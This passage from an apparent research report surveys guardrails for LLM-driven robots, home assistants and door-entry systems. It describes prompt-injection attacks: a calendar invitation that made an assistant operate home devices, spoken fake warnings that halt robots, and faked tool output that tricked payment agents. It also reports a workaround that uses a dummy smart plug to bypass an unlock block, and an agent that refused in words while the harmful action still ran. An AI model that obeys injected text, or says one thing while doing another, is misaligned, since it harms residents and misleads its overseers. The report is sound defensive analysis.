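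MADRA, in which several models debate a request, had the second-lowest bypass rate with GPT-4o as planner, at 22.08%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose to 47.91%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to attacks that adapt to the planner. But MADRA's bypass rate roughly doubled on one of the template attacks, from 29.67% to 61.33%, while Llama Guard's results on the same requests barely changed. It seems more likely that the benchmark changed the models in MADRA's debate along with the planner. If so, a debate that works with one set of models may not work with another.

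### Checking requests, plans and images

The benchmark results seem to favour checking requests over checking plans. When Llama Guard checked the plan instead of the request, it missed slightly more attacks and its false positive rate rose from 2.68% to 21.67%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. For example, a plan to make a salad may include picking up a knife and slicing.

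However, every attack in the benchmark was in the request itself, so a check on the request could examine the whole attack. The benchmark included no attacks like the notice that diverted the hospital robot.

An advantage of plan checks is also missing from the averages. Here are the lowest and highest bypass rates for each classifier across the five attacks, with GPT-4o as the planner.

| Classifier | Checking the request | Checking the plan |
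| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 14.77% to 67.22% | 40.60% to 48.49% |
| EMBGuard | 7.72% to 64.65% | 34.56% to 43.43% |

The plan checks probably performed so evenly because an attacker can reword a request in many ways, but the robot still needs much the same actions to cause the harm. An attacker who tried all five attacks and kept the most effective would get past either classifier about two-thirds of the time if it checked requests, but less than half the time if it checked plans.

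As mentioned earlier, both classifiers missed more attacks when they also received the robot's camera image. The increase was large.

| Classifier | What it checks | Bypass rate, text only | Bypass rate, text and image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Request | 40.00% | 54.46% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Plan | 44.42% | 66.11% |
| EMBGuard | Request | 33.07% | 64.07% |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 38.04% | 66.23% |

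The image also reduced false alarms. For plan checks, the false positive rate fell from 21.67% to 11.71% for Llama Guard and from 31.10% to 19.40% for EMBGuard. This made the classifiers more lenient, which an operator could partly offset by lowering the threshold. But the image also made them less accurate, as the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of safe tasks allowed fell from 67% to 61% for Llama Guard and from 65% to 57% for EMBGuard. The same pattern appeared with DeepSeek-V3.2.

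Wang and colleagues suspect that ordinary household objects were a distraction, but EMBGuard's training may also have contributed to its decline. Choi and colleagues trained it on photorealistic images with single actions and left the part of the model that processes images unchanged, whereas the benchmark gave it simulator images with a whole request or plan. EMBGuard's training can't explain Llama Guard's similar decline, though. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the text more weight or comparing the verdicts from text and image, but tested neither method.

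### When a check takes effect

Wang and colleagues also measured how long an episode ran before a guardrail stopped it, as a share of the time the same task took without a guardrail.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Running time before the stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | Request | 2% to 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | Plan | 30% to 88% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 51% to 115% |
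| RoboSafe | Each action | 86% to 261% |

AgentSpec's rules take almost no time to run, but its stops came late because it checks during execution. RoboGuard could take up to 381% of the normal time because each rejected plan led to another round of planning.

False alarms can make a guardrail look faster than it is, because a wrongly stopped task ends early. With EMBGuard checking requests, safe tasks took 96% as long on average as they did without a guardrail. With RoboSafe, they took 4.45 times as long, even though it intervened in most of them.

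### How far the benchmark applies

All the tests ran in a household simulator, so they provide no direct evidence about real robots, doors or presses. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 are also old models for late 2026. A newer planner might refuse more attacks, but it might also carry out more of the harmful plans it accepts. About 48% of the attacks that got past Llama Guard's text-only plan check caused harm. If the planner had carried out all of them successfully, the hazard success rate would have been 44% instead of 21%.

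The attacks were also aimed at the planner, so the benchmark's bypass rates probably understate how often an attacker who adapts to the guardrail would get past it.

### When most alarms are false

As at the staffed entrance, false alarms can far outnumber real ones when attacks are rare, and the benchmark's figures make it possible to calculate by how much. If *p* is the share of requests that are attacks, *c* the share of attacks that the guardrail catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

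share of alarms that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Llama Guard's text-only check on plans caught 55.58% of attacks and wrongly stopped 21.67% of safe requests. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, then out of 100,000 requests the guardrail would catch about 56 of the 100 attacks and stop about 21,648 of the 99,900 safe requests. About one in 390 of the requests it stopped (0.26%) would be an attack.

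The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056% for half the alarms to be real at the same catch rate. Anthropic's chatbot classifiers refused 0.05% of queries in their trial on real traffic, so a system that screens text can reach a rate that low. Llama Guard's rate on household plans is almost 400 times higher.

The table applies the same calculation to the other text-only checks with GPT-4o as planner.

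| Guardrail | Attacks caught per 100,000 requests | Legitimate requests stopped | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard, request | 60 | 2,677 | 2.19% |
| AgentSpec | 20 | 3,357 | 0.58% |
| Llama Guard, plan | 56 | 21,648 | 0.26% |
| EMBGuard, plan | 62 | 31,069 | 0.20% |
| RoboSafe | 93 | 90,909 | 0.10% |

A RoboSafe alarm barely changes the probability that a request is an attack, raising it from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 980.

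Under these assumptions, a household that makes 30 requests a day would receive about one attack a month. If Llama Guard checked the plans, it would stop six or seven legitimate requests every day, and the residents would probably turn it off long before it caught an attack.

A second check on the flagged plans could help, but for half of the remaining alarms to be real, it would have to dismiss 99.7% of the false alarms without dismissing any real attacks. The second check should use different evidence, such as whether the requester is authorized, to avoid repeating the first model's mistakes.

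The result also depends heavily on the attack rate. If one request in ten is hostile during a sustained attack, about 22% of Llama Guard's plan alarms would be real. An operator who knows an attack is under way should therefore take each alarm more seriously.

### Alarms that an attacker provokes

Some attackers want the robot to stop working. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies short phrases that sound like safety warnings. If the robot's microphone picks up such a phrase, speech-recognition software adds it to the text the planner reads, and the planner may halt the robot. The attack doesn't need to get past any refusal, because stopping is the correct response to a real warning.

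In a study from April 2026, Steinberg and Gal tested four models as the planner for a simulated household robot: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. In each trial, the model received a generated image of a room, a task, the conversation so far and a transcript of the audio, and chose an action. The researchers tried injecting 15 phrases in English and Chinese. Without an injected phrase, fewer than 0.5% of trials ended in a false stop.

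With the five most effective phrases and no defence, the robot halted in 67.6% of trials on average, ranging from 45.0% for InternVL3.5 to 84.0% for Qwen3-VL. Several different warnings usually worked better than one warning repeated, and in one test they halted Gemini-3-Flash in 98.3% of trials. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. This is sensible in a real emergency, but here all the warnings come from the same attacker.

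The researchers tested six defences, each of which adds an instruction to the planner's prompt. The table shows how often the robot halted and how often the attack disrupted its work. Disruption includes halts, needless alerts to a person, and turns in which the robot acknowledges the warning instead of continuing its task. The figures are averages across the four models for the five most effective phrases.

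| Instruction added to the prompt | Halted | Disrupted in any way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Be cautious and alert the operator, but do not stop | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through a list of checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Ignore commands and warnings in the audio | 11.7% | 40.9% |
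| Wait for several consistent warnings | 9.1% | 40.9% |

With the instruction to ignore the audio, results depended heavily on the model. Gemini-3-Flash's work was disrupted in 5.0% of trials. Qwen3-VL halted in 10.0% and acknowledged the warning without continuing its task in another 88.0%. Not all of this was due to the attack, because Qwen3-VL often did the same without an injected phrase. Steinberg and Gal estimate that the attack added 31.5 percentage points.

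Telling the models to ignore audio is also dangerous, because someone shouting a real warning would almost always fail to stop the robot. With this instruction, each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6%.

The instruction about registered voices did little because the planner reads a transcript, which doesn't contain the speaker's voice. The planner can use the camera to disprove a false warning about something visible, but it would need readings from the machine's own sensors to disprove one about a fault inside the machine.

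Removing most of Qwen3-VL's safety training didn't reduce the halting either. Across a wider set of phrases and prompts, the modified version halted in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the normal version. The halting therefore seems to come largely from the model's general tendency to follow instructions, at least in this model.

Changing how the robot receives instructions was more promising. Injected phrases halted the robot in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials, depending on the model, when the operator's instructions came through a separate text channel. They halted it in 4.9% to 14.0% of trials when the instructions and background speech both came through audio. These rates are lower than those in the table because they cover all the phrases and prompts.

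Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying the speaker before the speech becomes text, or using safety hardware and classifiers outside the planner. They tested none of these defences, and their study didn't include an external guardrail. A judge model that reads the same transcript as the planner could well make the same mistake. A physical emergency stop that works without the planner would let people nearby halt the machine in a real emergency, even if the planner no longer acted on every warning it heard.

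## Personal assistants that can act in the home and on accounts

A personal assistant can send messages, make payments and control devices in the home, and it reads emails, invitations and web pages that strangers can write. Unlike the attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an attack on an assistant can therefore arrive in something it reads while carrying out an innocent request.

The assistant acts through tool calls, each made up of a function name and its arguments, such as unlock(door = "front") or send_message(to = "Ana", text = "Running late"). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The developer gives the model a list of functions it may request. The model produces text, and the software around it uses the format to tell whether the text is an answer for the user or a tool call. If it is a call, the software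 runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again.

The model can therefore only output a request to unlock a door. A detector should check each call after the software recognises it and before the software runs it. At that point, the detector can read the exact function and arguments, along with the conversation that led to them.

### A calendar entry that opens the door

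Android Authority reports that researchers at the Black Hat security conference demonstrated how a single calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate lights, windows and a boiler. The user had only asked for a summary of the week. The devices activated later, when the user said something as ordinary as "thanks". Google had worked with the researchers to deploy fixes.

Suppose a resident asks a home assistant that controls a smart lock for today's appointments, and one of them is a stranger's invitation containing an instruction to unlock the front door. The assistant lists the appointments. After the resident thanks it, the assistant issues `unlock(door = "front")`.

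A text classifier finds nothing harmful in this call because the assistant makes the same call to let in a plumber. The classifier would be more likely to detect the problem in the calendar entry, if it could recognise the instruction there.

An origin check tests whether text from anyone other than the resident could have influenced the call, regardless of the wording. The stranger's invitation was in the conversation, so the software blocks the call.

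If the confirmation prompt "Unlock the front door?" appears on a resident's phone when they haven't asked to unlock it, they ought to refuse. But they may well tap yes if the prompt appears at 1:55 and a plumber is due at 2:00.

### Labels for trusted and untrusted data

The origin check comes from information-flow control, a set of methods from the 1970s for following data through a program. In the simplest version, every piece of data has a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any one of them is:

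T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with". A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its conversation, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced it. The software then allows a call with serious consequences to run only if the conversation that produced it and every argument that matters are trusted.

| Event | Label of the new item | Label of the conversation | Result |
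| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The resident asks for today's appointments | Trusted | Trusted | — |
| The assistant calls the calendar function | Trusted | Trusted | Runs |
| The calendar returns a stranger's invitation | Untrusted | Untrusted | — |
| The assistant lists the appointments | Untrusted | Untrusted | Appears on screen |
| The resident says thanks | Trusted | Untrusted | — |
| The assistant issues unlock(door = "front") | Untrusted | Untrusted | Blocked |

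The fifth row shows why the label has to cover the whole conversation. A check that only looked for a message from the resident just before the call would find "thanks" and let the call through.

*SPA* (2026), a system for assistants that keep data from one request to the next, treats a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted too. Otherwise an attacker could get an instruction accepted by having a model paraphrase it. The system also rejects any call with even one untrusted argument. If the resident asks the assistant to pay the plumber but the account number comes from an untrusted email, the system blocks the payment.

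A second kind of label lists who may read each piece of data. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may receive a text based on both. This rule stops leaks that can occur even when every tool call fits the user's request. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate, and the email includes sensitive data. The rule can't stop an agent from wrongly unlocking the front door, though, because unlocking it sends no data to anyone.

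Someone has to assign these labels. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. That makes for a clean experiment, but it means the labels already cover every field the attacks use. A home has less obvious entry points, such as a shared shopping list or the name a guest has given their phone. *APPA* (2026) gives results from unlabelled tools a separate "unknown" label instead of guessing, and a system that controls a lock should treat that label as untrusted.

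The method also treats the user's words as trusted, so it does not protect against jailbreaks. A smart speaker may accept anyone within earshot as the user, including someone shouting through the letterbox. The system therefore needs a separate, fixed policy for who is authorised to open the door.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The simple version is very restrictive. Once the assistant has read an invitation from a stranger, it can't open the door for the rest of that conversation, even if the resident asks directly.

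Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES to reduce this problem. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name, such as calendar_1. The planner can pass calendar_1 to another tool without reading its contents. If the resident wants a summary, the planner passes the variable to a second model, which can read the text but has no tools. The injected instruction reaches only this second model, which can't unlock anything. The planner's conversation stays trusted, so the resident can still ask it to let the plumber in.

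*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) traces this division between two models to a design by the programmer Simon Willison. CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, also uses this division. Its planner writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. A separate layer checks each tool call based on where its data came from, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in how much information the planner may receive. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES lets the planner open a variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted.

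Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat software. The table shows results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The simple planner reads everything directly. Task completion was measured in runs without an attack.

| Planner | Rules enforced | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
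| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | No | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Simple | Yes | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped the attacks with either planner. FIDES mainly recovered some of the usefulness lost to the rules, though not much with GPT-4o. Average task completion across the four settings was 84% for the unprotected planner, 42% for the simple planner with rules and 50% for FIDES with rules. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled the variables better and widened FIDES's average lead over the simple planner from about 8 percentage points to 16, so newer models may well lose less usefulness under the rules.

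The rules are meant to cause some of these failures. Many of the banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behavior that indirect injections exploit.

The zeros also depend on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the rules on. The researchers discounted them after inspection because the software had blocked the call, the rules permitted the action, or the attack had changed only some text. Changed text could still matter for a front door. A stranger's invitation can't make FIDES unlock the door, but it might make the summary say that the locksmith is outside and needs to be let in. If the resident believes this and asks for the door to be opened, FIDES treats the request as trusted and runs the call.

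Costa and colleagues also suggest an exception for tasks where the planner needs to know something about the hidden text. The second model can be limited to answering a question with "yes" or "no". Such a short answer can't carry an instruction, so the rules may let the planner act on it. In their example, the planner checks whether an email requests a meeting, then adds the meeting to the calendar. The exception would be a mistake for a lock, because a stranger who wrote the calendar entry would control the answer to "Is a visitor due now?", and a "yes" could unlock the door.

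### Asking the agent to check itself

Labels require changes throughout the assistant's software. A much simpler defence is to instruct the agent to think about harm before it acts. In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction on OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages on its owner's computer. Before each action, the agent had to state the concrete effect, including any data it would send or expose, and say whether the effect was harmful or the request malicious. If either was true, it had to refuse.

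The researchers gave the agent 117 dangerous requests, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model. They judged whether each request succeeded mainly by inspecting the computer afterwards, not by the agent's reply. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded without and with the self-check.

| Type of action | Requests | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
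| All | 117 | 71.51% → 18.23% | 40.64% → 9.97% |
| Changing system services or settings | 31 | 75.27% → 17.20% | 46.74% → 12.90% |
| Reading or changing sensitive files | 22 | 65.15% → 25.76% | 46.17% → 16.67% |
| Running code | 23 | 63.31% → 31.88% | 39.52% → 14.49% |
| Sending data out | 10 | 96.66% → 0.00% | 70.00% → 0.00% |
| Several of these in sequence | 31 | 70.79% → 9.68% | 21.72% → 2.15% |

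That is a large improvement for one added instruction. Requests to send data out went from the most successful type to the least successful, although there were only ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models don't treat sending something as risky until they have to state what will leave the computer. Running code remained DeepSeek's weakest point, and handling sensitive files remained Claude's, with running code close behind. A script's effect is probably harder to state in advance than an email's.

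However, in this self-check the same model proposes and judges the action. If a calendar entry leads the assistant to treat unlocking the door as part of a normal routine, the assistant can describe the effect accurately and still label the action harmless.

The test also used only direct requests. LITMUS includes versions in which the dangerous instruction is in a file, on a web page or in a "skill", a file of instructions that the agent loads to learn a task. The researchers didn't try the self-check on these versions, which are closer to the calendar attack. The self-check is itself a skill, so its instructions would have no priority over those in a malicious skill.

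Zhang and colleagues don't report how many legitimate requests the agent refused under the new instruction, though RoboSafe's results show how much that number can matter.

Even with the self-check on, in 2.28% of cases Claude refused in words but the dangerous operation still ran. These cases made up nearly a quarter of the attacks that still succeeded.

### What Google deploys and what the BSI advises

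Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five defences for Gemini. Classifiers scan emails and files for malicious instructions. Google also places reminders around the content to keep the model on the user's task. The software removes suspicious links, asks the user to confirm risky operations such as deleting calendar events, and notifies the user when it stops an attack.

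Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes rules about which tools an assistant may use after which others. Google can change these rules quickly because it doesn't have to retrain a model. A rule could forbid unlocking a door after reading a calendar, which would be a rough origin check. Gavish writes that further training has made attacks succeed less often, and that Google runs simulated attacks with and without each defence. He gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how well these defences work.

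Google is stricter about locks. Its help page says that Gemini can't perform some actions on security devices, such as unlocking a door, and sends the user to the Google Home app instead. Google also warns people not to rely on home controls for anything critical to safety or security. The lock maker Nuki says customers currently can't lock or unlock their doors by voice through Google Home, and attributes this to the switch to Gemini.

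With such a restriction, the assistant in the calendar example would have no unlock function to call, whatever text the invitation contained. The restriction also removes a feature people were using. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a Google community specialist replies to ElPell and suggests going back to the older Google Assistant, which still supported security-related actions.

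Some owners may try to get around Google's block on unlocking doors through Gemini. In the Wyze forum thread *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, a user named Joe complained that he could no longer unlock his door from the car. Someone suggested setting up a spare smart plug with nothing connected to it, and having the lock open whenever the plug turned on. This would defeat Google's block, because Gemini can turn on plugs. A judge model would also approve the command "turn on plug". One forum thread can't establish how common such arrangements are, but it shows that a check on tool calls has to account for what each device triggers.

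Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published its guide *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice* in November 2025. Security Affairs reports that the guide recommends filtering out malicious content and requiring the user's explicit confirmation before execution, and includes a checklist for developers. *BSI*, a summary by the software company ayedo, lists minimal privileges for the model, labels on data and actions, and structured prompts among the baseline measures. If that summary is accurate, the BSI considers something like an origin check a baseline measure.

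The guide doesn't show how well the measures work. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026) explains that the BSI collected them from public sources and verified that existing tools or software libraries already include them. Developers can therefore use them, but their availability doesn't show how many attacks they stop. The BSI itself warns that there is "no single bullet proof solution", as quoted in The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

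### Which actions deserve a prompt

Google and the BSI both rely partly on the user to say yes or no, which helps only if the user reads the question. After too many false alarms, people can start approving everything, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. They cite studies from 2011 and 2016 for this effect but don't measure it themselves. Their experiments assume a person who approves every legitimate call and stops every malicious one.

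One test counted the approval prompts from an agent that operates a web browser and asks before every click or keystroke that could have consequences. On a copy of GitLab, a site for software projects, the agent needed about three approvals per task, although the tasks were as small as posting a comment or voting for a post. At that rate, someone who gave it 20 such tasks a day would face about 60 prompts.

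An origin check can reduce this number, because the software has to ask only about calls that fail the check. The next table shows results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues' own system, extends FIDES by giving the planner the rules, so that it can look for a plan that doesn't break them.

| Agent | Prompts across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without a prompt |
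| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple planner that asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Simple planner that asks only after a failed origin check | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

This seems a fairer way to judge origin checks than measuring the drop in completed tasks, because an assistant without them has to either ask about everything or run risky calls unchecked.

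PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once, and the software then treats it as trusted. This replaces ten prompts with one, but a resident who skims a long invitation and endorses it also endorses any instruction hidden in it. Endorsement suits a short text that the resident can read in full, and it shouldn't give permission to operate locks or make payments.

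A sensible policy for a home depends on how much harm an action could do and whether the action can be traced to the resident's request. Here is one possible version.

| Action | The resident asked for it | Untrusted text may have prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch on a light | Run | Run and log |
| Change the heating | Run within set limits | Ask |
| Send a message | Run | Ask, showing the recipient and text |
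| Unlock the door or disarm the alarm | Ask on the resident's phone | Block |
| Pay a new account | Ask on the resident's phone | Block |

Blocking the most serious actions outright is safer than asking the resident to approve them, because a hurried resident might say yes to an attacker's request. The block is only a small inconvenience, since a resident who wants the door open can request it themselves.

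Asking for confirmation on the phone matters because the person talking to a smart speaker may be an intruder, who would also say yes if the speaker asked for confirmation aloud. In LITMUS, the simulated user who made the dangerous requests also answered the agent's questions, and said yes if the agent asked "Are you sure?"

The software should write the approval prompt from the actual tool call, because a manipulated assistant could describe unlocking the door as "finish checking your calendar". Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing where the data came from, though they leave the design of such prompts to future work. A prompt that said "Unlock the front door? You did not ask for this. It follows an invitation from an unknown sender" would be much harder to approve by accident than one that said only "Unlock the front door?"

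A log helps when someone approves an action they should have refused. OWASP recommends recording every action, its parameters and whether the policy allowed it, in storage the agent can't change. It also recommends watching for sensitive operations that follow the retrieval of outside material. The resident could then see that the door opened just after the assistant read a stranger's invitation, and delete the invitation before it triggered the door again.

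## Access control

A door-entry system outputs "grant" or "deny", and a wrong grant looks exactly like a right one. An investigator can use a home assistant's log to trace a wrongly opened door to a stranger's invitation, but a door-entry system often leaves no clue of this kind. A detector therefore needs other evidence, such as whether a live person is in front of the camera, what that person is allowed to open, and where else someone has used the same badge.

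The evidence differs between two kinds of system. A recognition system compares a face, fingerprint or voice with a stored one, and an attacker tries to fool its sensor. A visitor system built on a language model talks to people, looks up appointments and requests that the door be unlocked. Attackers try to get the door opened through what they say to the system.

### Fake faces, fingerprints and voices

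A face-recognition system scores how closely the camera image resembles the image on file, and opens the door if the score is high enough. A good photograph of an employee also resembles the employee, so a high score doesn't prove that the employee is there. In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a photograph, mask or recording to get around the system's rules. Presentation-attack detection, which vendors often sell as "liveness detection", looks for signs that the sensor is recording a live person, such as depth or small movements. It checks the system's input because the output contains nothing that would reveal the attack.

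The international standard for testing these detectors is ISO/IEC 30107-3. In it, ISO/IEC (2023) covers both missed attacks and false positives, and testers report a rate for each:

APCER = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks presented

BPCER = genuine users rejected as attacks / all genuine presentations

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the detector's version of a bypass rate, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is a false positive rate. *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a guide by the vendor VU Security, notes that the two trade off against each other. A buyer therefore needs both figures.

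Even with both, an average can mislead. ISO/IEC gives an example with ten types of fake.

| Type of fake | Attacks caught by System 1 | Attacks caught by System 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types 1 to 9 | 100% | 85% |
| Type 10 | 0% | 85% |
| All types together | 90% | 85% |

System 1 has the better average but is normally less secure, because anyone who discovers the tenth type of fake can get in every time. It would be the better choice if something else prevented that type of attack. For example, a guard at a staffed entrance would probably notice someone holding a tablet up to the camera, but nobody would notice at an unstaffed side door. The operator should therefore ask for the APCER of each type of fake and look at the highest.

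Testing every type of fake is impossible. A fake fingerprint's material, age, moisture and temperature can all affect the detector, and ISO/IEC estimates that current materials alone allow tens of thousands of types. A proper statistical test would need hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its error rates still wouldn't apply to the next new material. Ordinary tests of recognition accuracy are very different, because adding more people isn't expected to change the result much. A low APCER is good evidence that a detector catches the fakes in the test, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a new one.

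*ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), extracts of which appear in the Czech standards database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, warns against testing a fingerprint reader only on people with perfectly clean fingers. A reader with a low BPCER in such a test might still regularly reject mechanics. The standard also recommends more genuine presentations than the "Rule of 30" requires. Under this rule of thumb, a test must produce at least 30 errors before its error rate is relied on, which takes about 3,000 presentations if the true BPCER is 1%.

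A fake that gets past the detector may still not open the door, because the image also has to pass quality checks and match the employee. Suppose 10% of fakes get past the detector and 60% of those match. Only 6% would open the door, so the APCER of 10% would overstate the risk. Full-system tests measure the 6%, which is called the impostor attack presentation accept rate. A better copy of the employee's face would narrow the gap between the two rates. There is a similar gap between a robot guardrail's bypass rate and its hazard success rate.

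The standard covers only attacks at the sensor, according to ISO/IEC's summary. It doesn't cover attacks that send a recorded video directly into the recognition software, so a good result doesn't show that the cable or network behind the camera is secure. VU Security points out that the standard has no levels, and that the "level 1" and "level 2" buyers may see in claims of compliance belong to a testing programme run by the laboratory iBeta.

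### Letting the model propose and a policy decide

Presentation-attack detection doesn't help when a live person at the intercom tells a plausible story, which may well lead a language model to grant access. A safer design lets the model hold the conversation and propose granting access, while ordinary software opens the door only if the credential, door, time and role satisfy a fixed policy.

Suppose each expected visitor receives a one-time code that works at door 2 starting 15 minutes before the appointment. The policy would handle six proposals from the model as follows.

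| Person | Credential | Door | Time | Role | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten o'clock visitor | Valid code | Door 2 | 9:55 | Visitor | Grant |
| The same visitor | Valid code | Server room | 9:57 | Visitor | Deny: wrong door for this role |
| Intruder who knows the visitor's name | None | Door 2 | 9:50 | Unknown | Deny: no credential |
| Day-shift cleaner | Valid badge | Door 2 | 03:10 | Cleaner | Deny: outside permitted hours |
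| Intruder who claims the guard approved it | None | Door 2 | 9:50 | Unknown | Deny: no credential |
| Intruder with the visitor's code | Valid code | Door 2 | 9:50 | Visitor | Grant |

As with other rules, the software must get its facts from the building's own equipment and records (here, the code reader, door controller, clock and staff directory), not from the model. As the last row shows, the policy can establish that someone presented the visitor's code, but not that the person was the visitor.

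The Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes, is an open specification for checks of this kind on the tool calls of AI agents. Its "passport" is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. Before each tool call, the software around the agent stops and applies these tests in order:

1. Deny the call if the passport is invalid or suspended.
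2. Deny it if the passport doesn't list this kind of action.
3. Deny it if no policy exists for this kind of action.
4. Deny it if nobody has verified the agent's identity strictly enough for the policy.
5. Deny it if the call breaks any of the policy's rules.
6. Refer it to a person if the passport requires approval. Otherwise, allow it.

The rules can only compare values and look them up in lists. The software signs a record of each decision and denies the call if it can't reach the policy service. The reference version doesn't yet implement the referral to a person, so a building operator would have to add it.

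The check had a median delay of 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding network time, and 174 milliseconds when it ran locally. Uchibeke attributes the slower local result to running the check as a separate Python process. Either delay would be too short for someone waiting at a door to notice. A local copy of the policy would keep the entrance working when the internet connection fails.

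### Evidence from payment agents

The tests of the Open Agent Passport involve payments. Uchibeke's company ran a public competition in which people tried to talk a banking agent into transferring money. At the easiest tier, 74.6% of attempts succeeded, but none of the 879 attempts succeeded at the hardest tier, which had a $5,000 prize.

This comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The easiest tier allowed payments to anyone, whereas the hardest gave the agent no permission to make payments and set its spending limit at zero, so the check would have denied legitimate payments too.

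A later study, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), provides much better evidence. It replayed 4,371 attacks from the competition against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without the check. The table combines the three middle tiers, where the policy allowed payments to some recipients and forbade others.

| | Model alone | Model with the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
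| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check stopped the forbidden payments but allowed most transfers. It denied 187 of the 25,640 transfers it examined, 148 of them because of the recipient.

Even without the check, the models paid forbidden recipients in only about 0.18% of runs. The 140 cases came from just 24 of the 790 competition sessions, and 67 came from a single session. Because runs from the same session aren't independent, Uchibeke gives a cautious upper bound of 0.38% per session for the rate with the check in place, rather than claiming that it is zero.

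Most of the failures occurred after participants faked the output of the bank's own recipient check to show that the recipient had passed. In replays of whole conversations, 103 such attempts produced 111 of the 140 forbidden payments, affecting seven of the 14 models. The attempts failed against the fixed check, which compared the actual recipient with the list and ignored the conversation. Similarly, a visitor at an entrance might claim that the front desk has already cleared them. A fixed policy would check for the desk's own record of the clearance.

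These results support using fixed policies to decide which doors someone may open, but they only partly apply to identifying who is outside. Every request in the study came from an attack, and the check allowed over 99% of the transfers because they went to approved recipients and were within the limits. In a bank, this reduces the damage because the money goes to a known account. At an entrance, however, opening an approved door lets in whoever is standing outside, so the policy could let a persuasive intruder into the building even if it keeps them out of the server room.

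The study also included no legitimate requests, so it gives no false positive rate. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, a conflict of interest that both papers disclose. He has released the results and scoring code so that others can verify the figures.

The passport identifies the agent making the call. At an entrance, that agent is always the same visitor system, but the operator needs to identify the person talking to it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that uses a cryptographic code to tie each incoming message to a human sender, and reports that this blocked cases of false identity that a policy that checked only actions missed. A visitor can't sign spoken words with a cryptographic key, but a badge or one-time code can tie those words to a person in a similar way.

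### Checking the reason and closing other routes

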